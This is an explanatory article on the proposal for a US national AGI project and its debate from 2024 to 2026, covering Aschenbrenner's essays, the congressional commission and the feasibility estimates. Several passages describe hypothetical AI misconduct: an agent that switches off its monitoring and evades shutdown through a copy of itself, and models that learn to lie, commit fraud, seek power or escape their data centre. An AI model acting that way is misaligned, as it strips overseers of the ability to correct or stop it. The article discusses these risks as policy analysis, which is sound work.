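# The national AGI project idea in US policy, 2024–2025

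## What a national AGI project is and how US policy gets made

The national AGI project is a proposal in United States technology policy. Its supporters want the federal government to direct, and pay for much of, an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. They usually take as their model the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The idea reached a wide readership in June 2024 through *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China made it the first of its recommendations. Parts of the proposal also appear in the government measures of 2025, but the Manhattan Project label doesn't indicate which parts, because people apply it to many kinds of proposals. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian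 Alex Wellerstein reported calls for one on cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements.

### The terms

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. A single system that could audit a company, plan a chemistry experiment and draft a treaty, each as well as someone who does it for a living, would be a candidate. A program that beats everyone at chess and can do nothing else would not. Definitions vary, and the variation matters once a government promises to build the thing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) describes systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are two different bars. The higher one is close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans: a system, say, that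 could work out in a month the drug designs that leading laboratories would need decades to find. (Since autumn 2026 the White House has also used "superintelligence" as its official word for AI in general, which is a much looser use.)

Race framing presents AI policy as a contest with China that one side will win. In a report about China, the commissioners wrote of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. An official who wanted to fund the same research because it might cure diseases would not be using race framing. The framing matters in practice because it makes every delay look like a loss, including a delay for testing.

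Two kinds of harm come up throughout the debate. In misuse, people do harm with a system that works as they intend. For example, a terrorist group might ask a model how to make a virus more contagious, and the model might explain. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' or operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop. For example, a company might set an AI agent to cut its computing bill, and the agent might switch off the monitoring software to save money. When the engineers try to stop it, it carries on from a copy it has made on another machine. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, for instance by training that agent to report the cost of the monitoring software and leave the decision to the engineers.

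A government can reduce misuse by controlling people and access. It can require companies to vet customers, have models refuse certain requests, guard the model files against theft, and prosecute offenders. These measures do little to prevent loss of control, which can happen even in a secure facility where all the staff are cleared and well-intentioned. Preventing it requires measures that act on the system itself: tests before use, monitoring that the system cannot disable, a reliable way to shut it down, and a willingness to stop if the tests go badly. The two aims sometimes conflict. A model that obeys every request is well aligned with its user but easy to misuse. Secrecy helps protect a dangerous model from theft, but it also excludes outside researchers who might notice the model misbehaving. A national project would probably bring guards, clearances and secrecy, so it would be better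 equipped against theft and misuse than against loss of control.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The bomb project ran from 1942 to 1946 and had a single goal. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 comparison, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, treats this clarity as one of the main differences between the project and later federal research drives. AGI fits this model awkwardly because, while a bomb either explodes or doesn't, definitions as loose as the commission's could leave officials arguing for years over whether anyone had "acquired" AGI.

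Scientists led the early research on the atomic bomb, but after the Army Corps of Engineers took over direction in 1942, they played a supporting role in a construction enterprise, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Energy Department's history of the programme. General Leslie Groves took command that September. By November, he and the committee above him had cancelled one of four methods of making bomb fuel and sent the other three to full-scale production without pilot plants. State direction in this strong sense means that officials choose which technical route gets built.

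Companies did much of the building. Groves courted the chemical firm DuPont with appeals to patriotism, and DuPont took on the plutonium work even though its managers thought mass production by 1945 was unlikely. Wellerstein notes that around 80% of the money went to the plants that made bomb fuel and only 4% to Los Alamos, the project's central scientific laboratory. Similarly, chips and power stations might well take most of an AGI project's budget.

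Secrecy affected both how the project was funded and who could check its dangers. Vannevar Bush, the scientist-administrator who oversaw the early work, told President Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous", so the first money came from special funds at Roosevelt's discretion. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the project. Soviet spies infiltrated it despite the secrecy. In November 1942 the project's executive committee discovered that the physicist Arthur Compton was building the first reactor in the middle of Chicago and had told neither the committee nor Groves. Groves and a few project scientists spent several days satisfying themselves that a runaway chain reaction was very unlikely. They were right, but nobody outside the project could check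 their conclusion.

The project also had first claim on scarce materials. The priority rating on a wartime purchase order determined which order a factory had to fill first. The Manhattan District (1947), in the priorities volume of its official history, lists an overall rating of AA-3 in July 1942, AA-2X in March 1943 and the higher AA-1 only in July 1944. Officials had kept the rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. Its strongest claim came from AAA, the top rating, which the District could put on individual orders from 26 September 1942. The commission wanted AI to have the modern counterpart, the DX rating, which is the highest priority a US defence order can carry.

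The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion at the time, against an early estimate of about $148 million. In today's prices, it cost between $30 billion and $40 billion, depending on the price index. Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, prefers an economy-wide index to a consumer price index because "atomic bombs are not really consumer goods". The sum was not enormous by wartime standards. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the average cost of each of the four bombs and test devices at $5 billion, and the wartime cost of tanks at $64 billion.

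The Manhattan Project looks bigger when measured as a share of the economy. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the project took 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, which would be about $122 billion now. Speakers can therefore use "as big as the Manhattan Project" to mean either about $35 billion in total or about $122 billion in a single year, depending on which suits their argument.

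The Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon, reached the same share of GDP. The Congressional Research Service figures for the two are:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Cost in money of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
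| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

(Berg and Ho give 0.8% of GDP for the Apollo years, but that counts all of NASA.)

Apollo was a public program, which shows that a national project doesn't have to be secret. Congress decided to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union had sent the first human into space, and its members knew what they were paying for. Many Americans objected, and some thought it was extravagant Cold War propaganda. Wellerstein points out that it is odd to call openly for a new Manhattan Project, since security officers would have silenced anyone who did so for the original.

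The two programmes had a single customer, the government. Federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s had to produce things that private buyers wanted, and it was less successful. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal venture to support projects too risky for industry, ended in 1986 after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration declined to back it. AI already has a great many private customers, and in this respect it resembles energy more than bombs or moon landings. A government that took charge of the leading laboratories would take over working businesses as well as place orders.

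### Four features

By these precedents, a national AGI project is a programme with AGI as its stated aim, public money, state direction of the work, and priority over other claims on chips, power and people. It need not be secret, since Apollo was not. Using contractors does not determine whether a programme qualifies, since both earlier programmes relied on them.

Berg and Ho define an AI Manhattan Project differently, as one that the US government initiates, that pools the private sector's computing power, and whose spending reaches a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. This definition suits their question, which is how large a model such a project could train. But it would also include a scheme in which companies pooled their chips at their own expense and ran the research themselves. Who pays and who decides matter more for judging what a government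 has taken on.

A hypothetical company announces that it will build AGI, and Congress gives it $20 billion in grants and the use of federal land. The company chooses its own research, sells its own products, and waits its turn for chips like any other buyer. This is a subsidy, because the government is only helping the company pursue its own aim. The company would be carrying out a national AGI project if the Defense Department installed an officer with the power to decide which models it trains, gave its chip orders top-priority DX ratings, and declared AGI the purpose of the grants.

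A hypothetical Energy Department programme that used AI to find better battery materials would not be a national AGI project, even if a president compared it to the Manhattan Project. It would resemble one much more closely than the previous example, because Congress would fund it, officials would choose the projects, and its scientists would get priority access to the department's supercomputers. But its aim would be better batteries, and it could achieve that even if AI models stopped improving.

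The features come in degrees. The stated aim is the easiest to fake or hide, since a government could pursue AGI under a less conspicuous name. But outsiders can check a stated aim, and officials know from it what they will have to answer for.

### What each instrument can do

Official documents differ enormously in force, and coverage of AI policy often runs them together.

The weakest is an advisory recommendation. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000. Its 12 members, whom congressional leaders appoint, hold hearings and send Congress a report by 1 December each year. The commission's *Charter* gives them no power to make law or run programmes, and Congress was free to ignore all 32 recommendations in their 2024 report. Advisory recommendations can still be adopted. Another advisory body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, made 82 in 2020, and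 Ma and Montgomery's *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (2024) found that about 80% were in force or nearly so by September 2024. That count comes from the Solarium Commission's successor project, so it may be generous.

When company heads announce an investment at the White House, as they did with the Stargate data-centre venture, hosting them does not commit the government to anything. The president's presence suggests that permits will come easily, which investors value. The companies can still shrink the plan later, and no public money is involved unless someone with the authority to spend it does so.

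An action plan, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025, sets out what an administration wants its agencies to do. Officials have reason to take it seriously because it comes from their superiors. It is not law, so each item depends on an agency that already has the power and budget to carry it out.

An executive order is a formal instruction from the president, usually to federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, it has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. In Executive Order 14363, for example, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and gave the energy secretary deadlines. Section 7 makes the whole order subject to existing law and "the availability of appropriations",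 and rules out any new right enforceable in court. A later president can revoke an order. According to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*, Congress can override an order that rests on delegated power, but cannot directly revoke one that rests on powers the Constitution gives the president alone.

A statute can do much more. Congress could use one to found an agency, grant the multiyear contracting authority that the commission asked for, or order the DX rating. But a statute that only authorises a programme does not fund it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* states. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, which is a law that lets an agency spend money. Congress usually authorises first and appropriates second. However, according to GAO's *Federal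 Budget* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, no general rule requires a specific authorisation of funds beforehand, and a law that gives an agency a job is normally enough. So if some agency already had the job, Congress could fund an AGI project with a few lines in a spending bill.

A president acting alone could supply some of the four features. Declaring AGI the aim requires only the president's signature. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, lets the government put its orders ahead of others, and Berg and Ho count more than 100 uses of it during the COVID pandemic. But a president would need Congress for funding on the scale of $122 billion a year.

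### Main events, June 2024 to December 2025

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
- 19 November 2024: The US-China commission recommends a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme to Congress.
- 21 January 2025: OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate at the White House.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on American leadership in AI, which calls for an action plan.
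- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- 24 November 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14363, which launches the Genesis Mission.
- 18 December 2025: Trump signs the annual defence authorisation act, which orders a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

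## The 2024 argument for a government AGI project, and the objections

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* two months after OpenAI fired him from its superalignment team, which looked for ways to control superintelligence. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking internal information. He says the real reason was a memo in which he criticised the company's security. He launched a hedge fund alongside the 165-page series, and according to Fortune it grew to more than $1.5 billion by betting on companies that supply chips, power and other infrastructure for AI. He therefore profits if investors come to share his view. An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had mostly written up what people inside the leading laboratories already believed.

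His case for a government project comes down to five premises, which he spreads over several chapters:

1. AGI is near, and could plausibly arrive by 2027.
2. It will lead quickly to superintelligence, which gives the country that has it a decisive military advantage.
3. Private laboratories cannot keep its secrets from China.
4. Only the state can secure it and command it responsibly.
5. A lead over China buys time to solve alignment.

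The premises depend on each other. A US lead is of little use if China can copy the model files, and such theft matters much less if the lead has no military value.

### The forecast and the recommendation

In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it, and he calls this main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He expects Washington to behave as it did in early 2020, when officials played down COVID for weeks and Congress then appropriated trillions of dollars. He thinks opinion might shift after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure on its own, or after the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories. He expects opinion to shift in 2026 or 2027 and the project to start between late 2026 and 2028, when a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

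He thinks the government is more likely to form a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud companies, like the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing, than to put the researchers on the army's payroll. The laboratories would merge into it more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for the chips and power, and the Senate might confirm the senior officials. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would join. Other countries would get a share of the civilian benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. This arrangement would have all four features of a national AGI project, even if all the researchers remained company employees.

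Aschenbrenner also recommends the project he predicts. He calls it the only sane option and argues that if it is coming anyway, it should start early, because the government will need a couple of years to tighten security and build a working merged laboratory. The forecast and the recommendation need different evidence. The forecast will be wrong if no project has started by the end of 2028. The recommendation could still be right in that case, since governments often fail to do what they should, and it could be wrong even if the project starts on time. He concedes as much when he writes that the project is inevitable but might not be done well.

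Such a forecast may also help bring about what it predicts. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his account performative, arguing that by treating AI as a matter of national survival, he makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Nobody can measure this effect, but Chinese officials who read that the United States is bound to build a superweapon have a reason to start building one.

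### What he says about losing control

In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously but says misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk. He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and permanent dictatorships. He describes reliable control of AI systems much smarter than people as "an unsolved technical problem", but a solvable one, and says he is "not a doomer". He also says that failure could easily be catastrophic, and that without a very concerted effort nobody will be able to guarantee that a superintelligence won't go rogue.

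His technical worry starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made ChatGPT usable. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This works only as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, no rater can tell whether the code contains a back door. Aschenbrenner also expects companies to train models by trial and error on long tasks, such as running a business for profit. A model may learn to lie, commit fraud and seek power because doing so sometimes helps it succeed. His examples of failure range from an agent committing fraud or a model copying itself out of its data centre to something like a robot rebellion.

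Leopold Aschenbrenner most fears how fast AI could improve. He thinks that once AI systems can do AI research, they may go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less than a year, which he calls an intelligence explosion. Engineers normally find a method's flaws while the consequences are still small, but in an intelligence explosion the first serious failure they see might already be a disaster.

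His plan has two stages. Researchers would first align systems only somewhat smarter than themselves. They would use AI assistants to point out suspicious lines of code, study whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones, and look inside models for signs of lying. Then they would set millions of copies of these systems to work on aligning the next generation. Aschenbrenner is open about the obvious weakness, which is that the researchers might not know whether their automated colleagues were reporting honestly. He therefore wants further layers of defence:

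- computers with no outside connection;
- monitoring that might use as much computing power as the models under watch;
- training data without biology or chemistry;
- as little training as possible that rewards only the outcome of long tasks.

A company could do all of this, but the state would add a chain of command that could make difficult decisions, such as delaying a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous. Aschenbrenner doubts that competing companies would make such decisions, though he isn't confident that a government would make them well either. He wants red lines, such as a requirement that a model's written reasoning stay readable, but he doesn't say what result would oblige the project to stop, or who could overrule a director who wanted to continue.

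*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes some of the missing rules, including risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can trigger, protected channels for dissent, and the freedom to give up rapid development if the evidence suggests that nobody can do it safely. That freedom would be hard to keep in a project that existed to win a race.

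### How near AGI is

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that models could take over an AI researcher's or engineer's job by 2027. This is a narrower claim than saying they will be able to do every cognitive task. He reached it by extending past trends. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about threefold a year, and better algorithms had made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Models had also improved through what he calls "unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot tools and letting it work through a problem in steps. These gains had taken models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2, in 2019) to that of a bright high-school student (GPT-4, in 2023), and he expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027. He warned that the laboratories were running out of internet text and that progress could stall without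 new methods.

Kannegieter (2024), in the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that extrapolating from the trend lines required several leaps of faith. Kannegieter argued that models matched patterns in their training data rather than reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic never passed 10% on numbers of five or more digits. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that don't depend on language, the best model scored 43%, while people averaged 84%. Kannegieter added that models also made things up, and that an automated researcher building on its own fabrications would soon be useless. The article cited a survey in which AI researchers did not expect even odds of automating work like their own until 2060.

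Most of this evidence is now out of date. As of December 2026, AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and write most of the leading laboratories' code. They do a growing share of AI research, though they have not replaced AI researchers. 2027 now looks like a much better guess than 2060.

Kannegieter's argument about policy has held up better. Leaders who think a contest for survival will end within three years can justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories and shutting out foreign researchers. If they have ten years, they can spend them on alignment and on building trust with rivals. Short timelines also weaken the case for the project, because the government would have to organise the largest merger in the history of the technology industry while the technology changed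 from month to month.

### A bomb or a general input

The military premise rests on an analogy with the Gulf War of 1991. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner notes that the American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He argues that if superintelligent systems could compress a century of military research into a decade, a lead of one to three years in AI might matter as much. He thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

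However, military importance alone has rarely led to a Manhattan Project. Modern armies depend on electricity, steel, computers and the internet, but the United States left these industries mostly in private hands and guarded only the last few steps in making weapons, such as the blueprints for a particular bomber. Nuclear bombs are unusual because they have no use except as weapons. An AI model may be more like electricity. It becomes useful to an army only after someone connects it to tools, secret data and a specific job, and armies already know how to keep those things secret.

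The reply is that electricity has no equivalent of a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. A spy who steals the weights has the finished model and needs only chips to run it, while stolen plans for a jet engine still require a factory and skilled engineers. Training is the expensive step that a rival would struggle to repeat, much as enriching uranium was for the bomb. This is a good reason to guard the weights and restrict chip exports, but a weaker reason for officials to choose the research, since a company can guard a file under government supervision and still decide what to train.

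How decisive a lead would be also depends on the speed of progress. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that AI would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if military capability jumped suddenly. With gradual progress, other countries could build their own systems and keep up. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to hold a large lead for long. Aschenbrenner says a lead of mere months could plausibly be decisive, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. Without one, his military premise supports only the familiar advice that the United States should stay ahead.

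### Secrets and command

Aschenbrenner rests almost his whole case on the risk of theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he complains that AI laboratories compare their security with ordinary start-ups' security, when they will eventually face China's Ministry of State Security. He worries less about the weights of 2024 models than about the methods the laboratories were already developing for AGI, some of which he thinks a spy could pass on in an hour-long call. His project would vet its researchers, watch them constantly, house them in secure facilities and limit their freedom to leave.

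Government projects can also leak secrets, as Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project showed. Katzke and Futerman note that staff could still be bribed or extorted, or have a change of heart. Harsh security might put off the best researchers, and putting the project on a single site would give an enemy one target to attack. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) found that such a project would be hard to set up and secure. The report drew on a year's work and more than 100 interviews with people such as special forces operators and laboratory executives.

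Aschenbrenner's premise survives these objections, because it requires only security much better than a start-up's. But the objections leave open a middle course, in which the intelligence agencies help private laboratories protect their files while the companies continue to direct their own work. He says that good security would require extensive cooperation with those agencies, but he doesn't show that it would require a merger.

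His argument for putting the government in command is about legitimacy. He argues that nobody would let a chief executive control nuclear weapons, and he thinks superintelligence will be at least as powerful. In his view, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for more than two centuries, while the AI laboratories' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".

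Katzke and Futerman answer that whoever controlled such a system inside the government would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup far easier. A hurried and secret project would give the public no say in how to prevent one. Aschenbrenner's own warning about dictators supports this objection. He writes that robotic soldiers could be perfectly obedient and so end the risk of rebellion. An American president with the same soldiers would no longer need generals to carry out orders, and the generals' power to refuse is one of the checks Aschenbrenner relies on. Senate confirmation of the project's leaders would help a little. A company that controlled the same system without answering to the Senate would still be worse, so the objection counts more against building superintelligence soon than against putting the state in charge of it.

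### Whether a lead buys safety

The alignment premise separates Aschenbrenner from people who simply want to beat China. He argues that with a two-month lead the United States would rush through the intelligence explosion with no margin for safety, while with a two-year lead it could use part of the lead for safety, for example by stopping for six months to test its systems or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. He considers a safety treaty unrealistic while the race is close, because either side could gain a decisive edge through a secret crash programme. He proposes that once the United States has clearly won, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

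A lead over rivals allows time for safety testing only if the project's leaders are willing to give up some of that lead. Each month of testing brings the rival a month closer, and the leaders would have only rough intelligence about how close it was. Aschenbrenner imagines them facing ambiguous safety results at the same time as a report that China has stolen the weights. He asks what they should do but doesn't answer.

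Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that winning the race would be dangerous even on its supporters' own assumptions. If a system could overpower every army in the world, it could also overpower the country that built it. And if the lead is decisive because capabilities jump suddenly, engineers will have very little time to develop controls for the new system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They write that if people start full-speed automated AI research with today's safeguards, loss of control is "highly likely and the default". They recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.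 They fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a chance of ten per cent or more.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why a rational government might still race. Suppose American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider as bad as losing control. Building it is then the safer choice. But different assumptions can easily reverse that conclusion. If the project also brought a 12% chance of war, the total risk of disaster would rise to about 21%, making restraint safer. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would also make restraint the safer choice.

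Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma. These are their illustrative payoffs, where a higher number is better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

The United States does better to hold back if China holds back (10 rather than 2) and to race if China races (1 rather than 0). The right choice therefore depends on how far it trusts China to hold back. If *p* is the probability that China does so, the expected payoff to the United States is 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better when *p* is above one in nine. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a country does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint. If the 2 in the table were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side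 did.

The dispute is therefore about how good winning alone would be. Aschenbrenner thinks a clear American victory would be the safest outcome available. Katzke and Futerman think the winner would probably face war, an uncontrollable system or the end of its own democracy. The payoffs reflect that judgement but are not evidence for it.

Trust would also require some way to check what the other side was doing. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because it would stand apart from the rest of the economy. That is doubtful when companies train their most capable models for ordinary customers, on the same chips they use for everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a treaty would be toothless without verification and the threat of force. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues, however,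 that self-interest alone could drive countries towards a moratorium. The trap argument does show that a supporter of the race can't treat its dangers as a separate problem to solve after winning, but it leaves open whether the United States could get a deal with China that it could verify.

### How China would respond

Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China to let the United States finish, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it wouldn't. They picture the project as a desert compound visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. China would see the project as a threat whatever the outcome, because it would be in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of their system, and at their mercy if they kept control.

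So China would try to stop the work. It could begin by spying on the project, then have insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training data. If that failed, it could attack the cooling systems or nearby power stations and, as a last resort, the data centres themselves. The Americans could build underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They conclude that rival powers already deter each other from such projects by threatening sabotage, and that an American attempt would typically lead to extreme escalation.

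Katzke and Futerman reach a similar place by elimination. They see three ways in which the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war:

- China might not have noticed how much superintelligence matters, but then there would be no race to win.
- The Americans might hide their progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much power and so many chips.
- China might think that it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no lead to spend on safety.

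The last case is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's argument, because the comfortable lead he wants for alignment would give China the strongest reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from, more likely to end in war.

Aschenbrenner anticipated much of this. He writes that the project must defend its data centres against sabotage and outright attack, and that the incentives for a first strike will be tremendous. He proposes offering China a deal once it can see that it has lost. But China would have to believe the offer when the United States no longer needed to keep its word.

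A better reply is that sabotage may not work as a deterrent. China would have to know how close the project was, act before it was too late and judge correctly how the United States would retaliate. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that worries about loss of control of AI, has argued that the scheme needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. The objection also applies to private projects. Hendrycks and colleagues say that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". A government programme would affect Chinese security no more than a private one with the same chips, but it would remove any doubt about what the American state intended to do with the result.

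### How large a project could be

In July 2025, Berg and Ho used two methods to estimate how large a training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027.

The spending route assumes $244 billion a year for three years, the share of GDP that went to NASA at the height of Apollo. They take 80% of it for hardware and assume that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. An H100, the standard AI chip of the time, gave about 22 billion operations per second per dollar. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. A less precise number format doubles that speed. The sum is:

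0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Apollo's own share of GDP, about half of NASA's, would give about 6 × 10²⁸.

In the pooling route, the government would gather the chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho use Nvidia's chip sales to project purchases of about $230 billion a year and a stock equal to 27 million H100s. They say these chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, which looks slightly high. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. With the 40% efficiency and the number format used in the spending route, 27 million of them would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations in that time. This is close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which is about 500 times the largest training run up to then and 10,000 times GPT-4's.

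An earlier Epoch AI report had looked at whether companies could reach 3 × 10²⁹ by 2030, so a national project might get there at least two years sooner. Much of that gain would come from pooling. Berg and Ho expect pooling to multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five, even with no new money or power stations. That is about a year of normal growth.

They estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use. Companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could invoke the Defense Production Act for the project's orders. The power figure is the weakest part of the estimate because it appears to assume that a chip doing 40% of its possible arithmetic draws only 40% of its power. Chips waiting for data still use a lot of electricity. At full draw, the chips would need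 about 18 gigawatts, and the planned gas plants would supply less than half of that.

Berg and Ho give other reasons for caution. The United States might launch such a project only in a crisis over Taiwan, which could cut off its supply of chips. A large training run also needs a series of smaller trial runs, and money can't speed those up very much. Finally, the number of operations alone doesn't determine how capable the model would be, because capability also depends on algorithms. Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms.

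The spending route can no longer deliver anything by the end of 2027, because it needed Apollo-sized budgets from 2025 onwards and Congress never approved them. The pooling route remains possible because companies kept buying chips, probably faster than Berg and Ho assumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from 2026, reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion. It also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A merger of laboratories like the one Aschenbrenner predicts would therefore miss much of this computing power. To get the rest, the government would have to take chips from businesses using them for other things.

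### The forecasts in December 2026

Aschenbrenner attached dates and sizes to his predictions, many of them in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, so readers can check them.

| Forecast from June 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027 | Ahead of schedule: approaching $1 trillion |
| Largest training cluster at about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030 | Growth since mid-2024 is too slow for the later figures |
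| Models able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Close: models do a growing share of the research |
| Government project under way between late 2026 and 2028 | No project; the laboratories remain separate companies |
| Intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029, superintelligence by 2030 | Too early to judge |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, Aschenbrenner's 1 gigawatt in 2026 would grow to about 5 gigawatts in 2028 and 28 in 2030. Epoch AI's older *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected an even lower figure for 2030, 9 gigawatts. With doubling every ten months, a private company would reach the 7.4 gigawatts of Berg and Ho's project in late 2028 or 2029, a year or two after their date.

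He was right about how quickly the technology and the investment would grow, and the period in which he expected a government project has another two years to run. But he expected Congress to find trillions for chips and power, and private investors have so far paid for most of them. That removes one of the pressures he thought would make the laboratories turn to the government. The case for a takeover now depends more on concerns about theft, command and safety than it did when he wrote.

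## The congressional commission's call for a race to AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published its AGI recommendation on 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays and two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The essays may have persuaded people around Trump, and those people may have persuaded the commission, but the main evidence for this account is the order of the dates.

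### How the idea reached officials

In July 2024 Cat Zakrzewski reported in The Washington Post that allies of Trump had drafted an executive order on AI for a second term. They proposed a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, a quick review of regulations they considered burdensome, and industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The draft became public a month after Aschenbrenner's essays and used the same comparison, but it has little else in common with them. Aschenbrenner wanted a single project, under state command, to build superintelligence. The comparison is so common that writers can easily make it without having read each other. Trump signed the first AI order of his second term on 23 January 2025, and it did not include any Manhattan Projects.

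In September 2024 Trump's daughter Ivanka recommended the essays on X as "an excellent and important read". She had worked in the White House during his first term but had no official role in 2024. Her post shows that the essays had reached people very close to the candidate, but not that anyone acted on them. It also came late in the commission's work, since the report was current as of 11 October, before the election.

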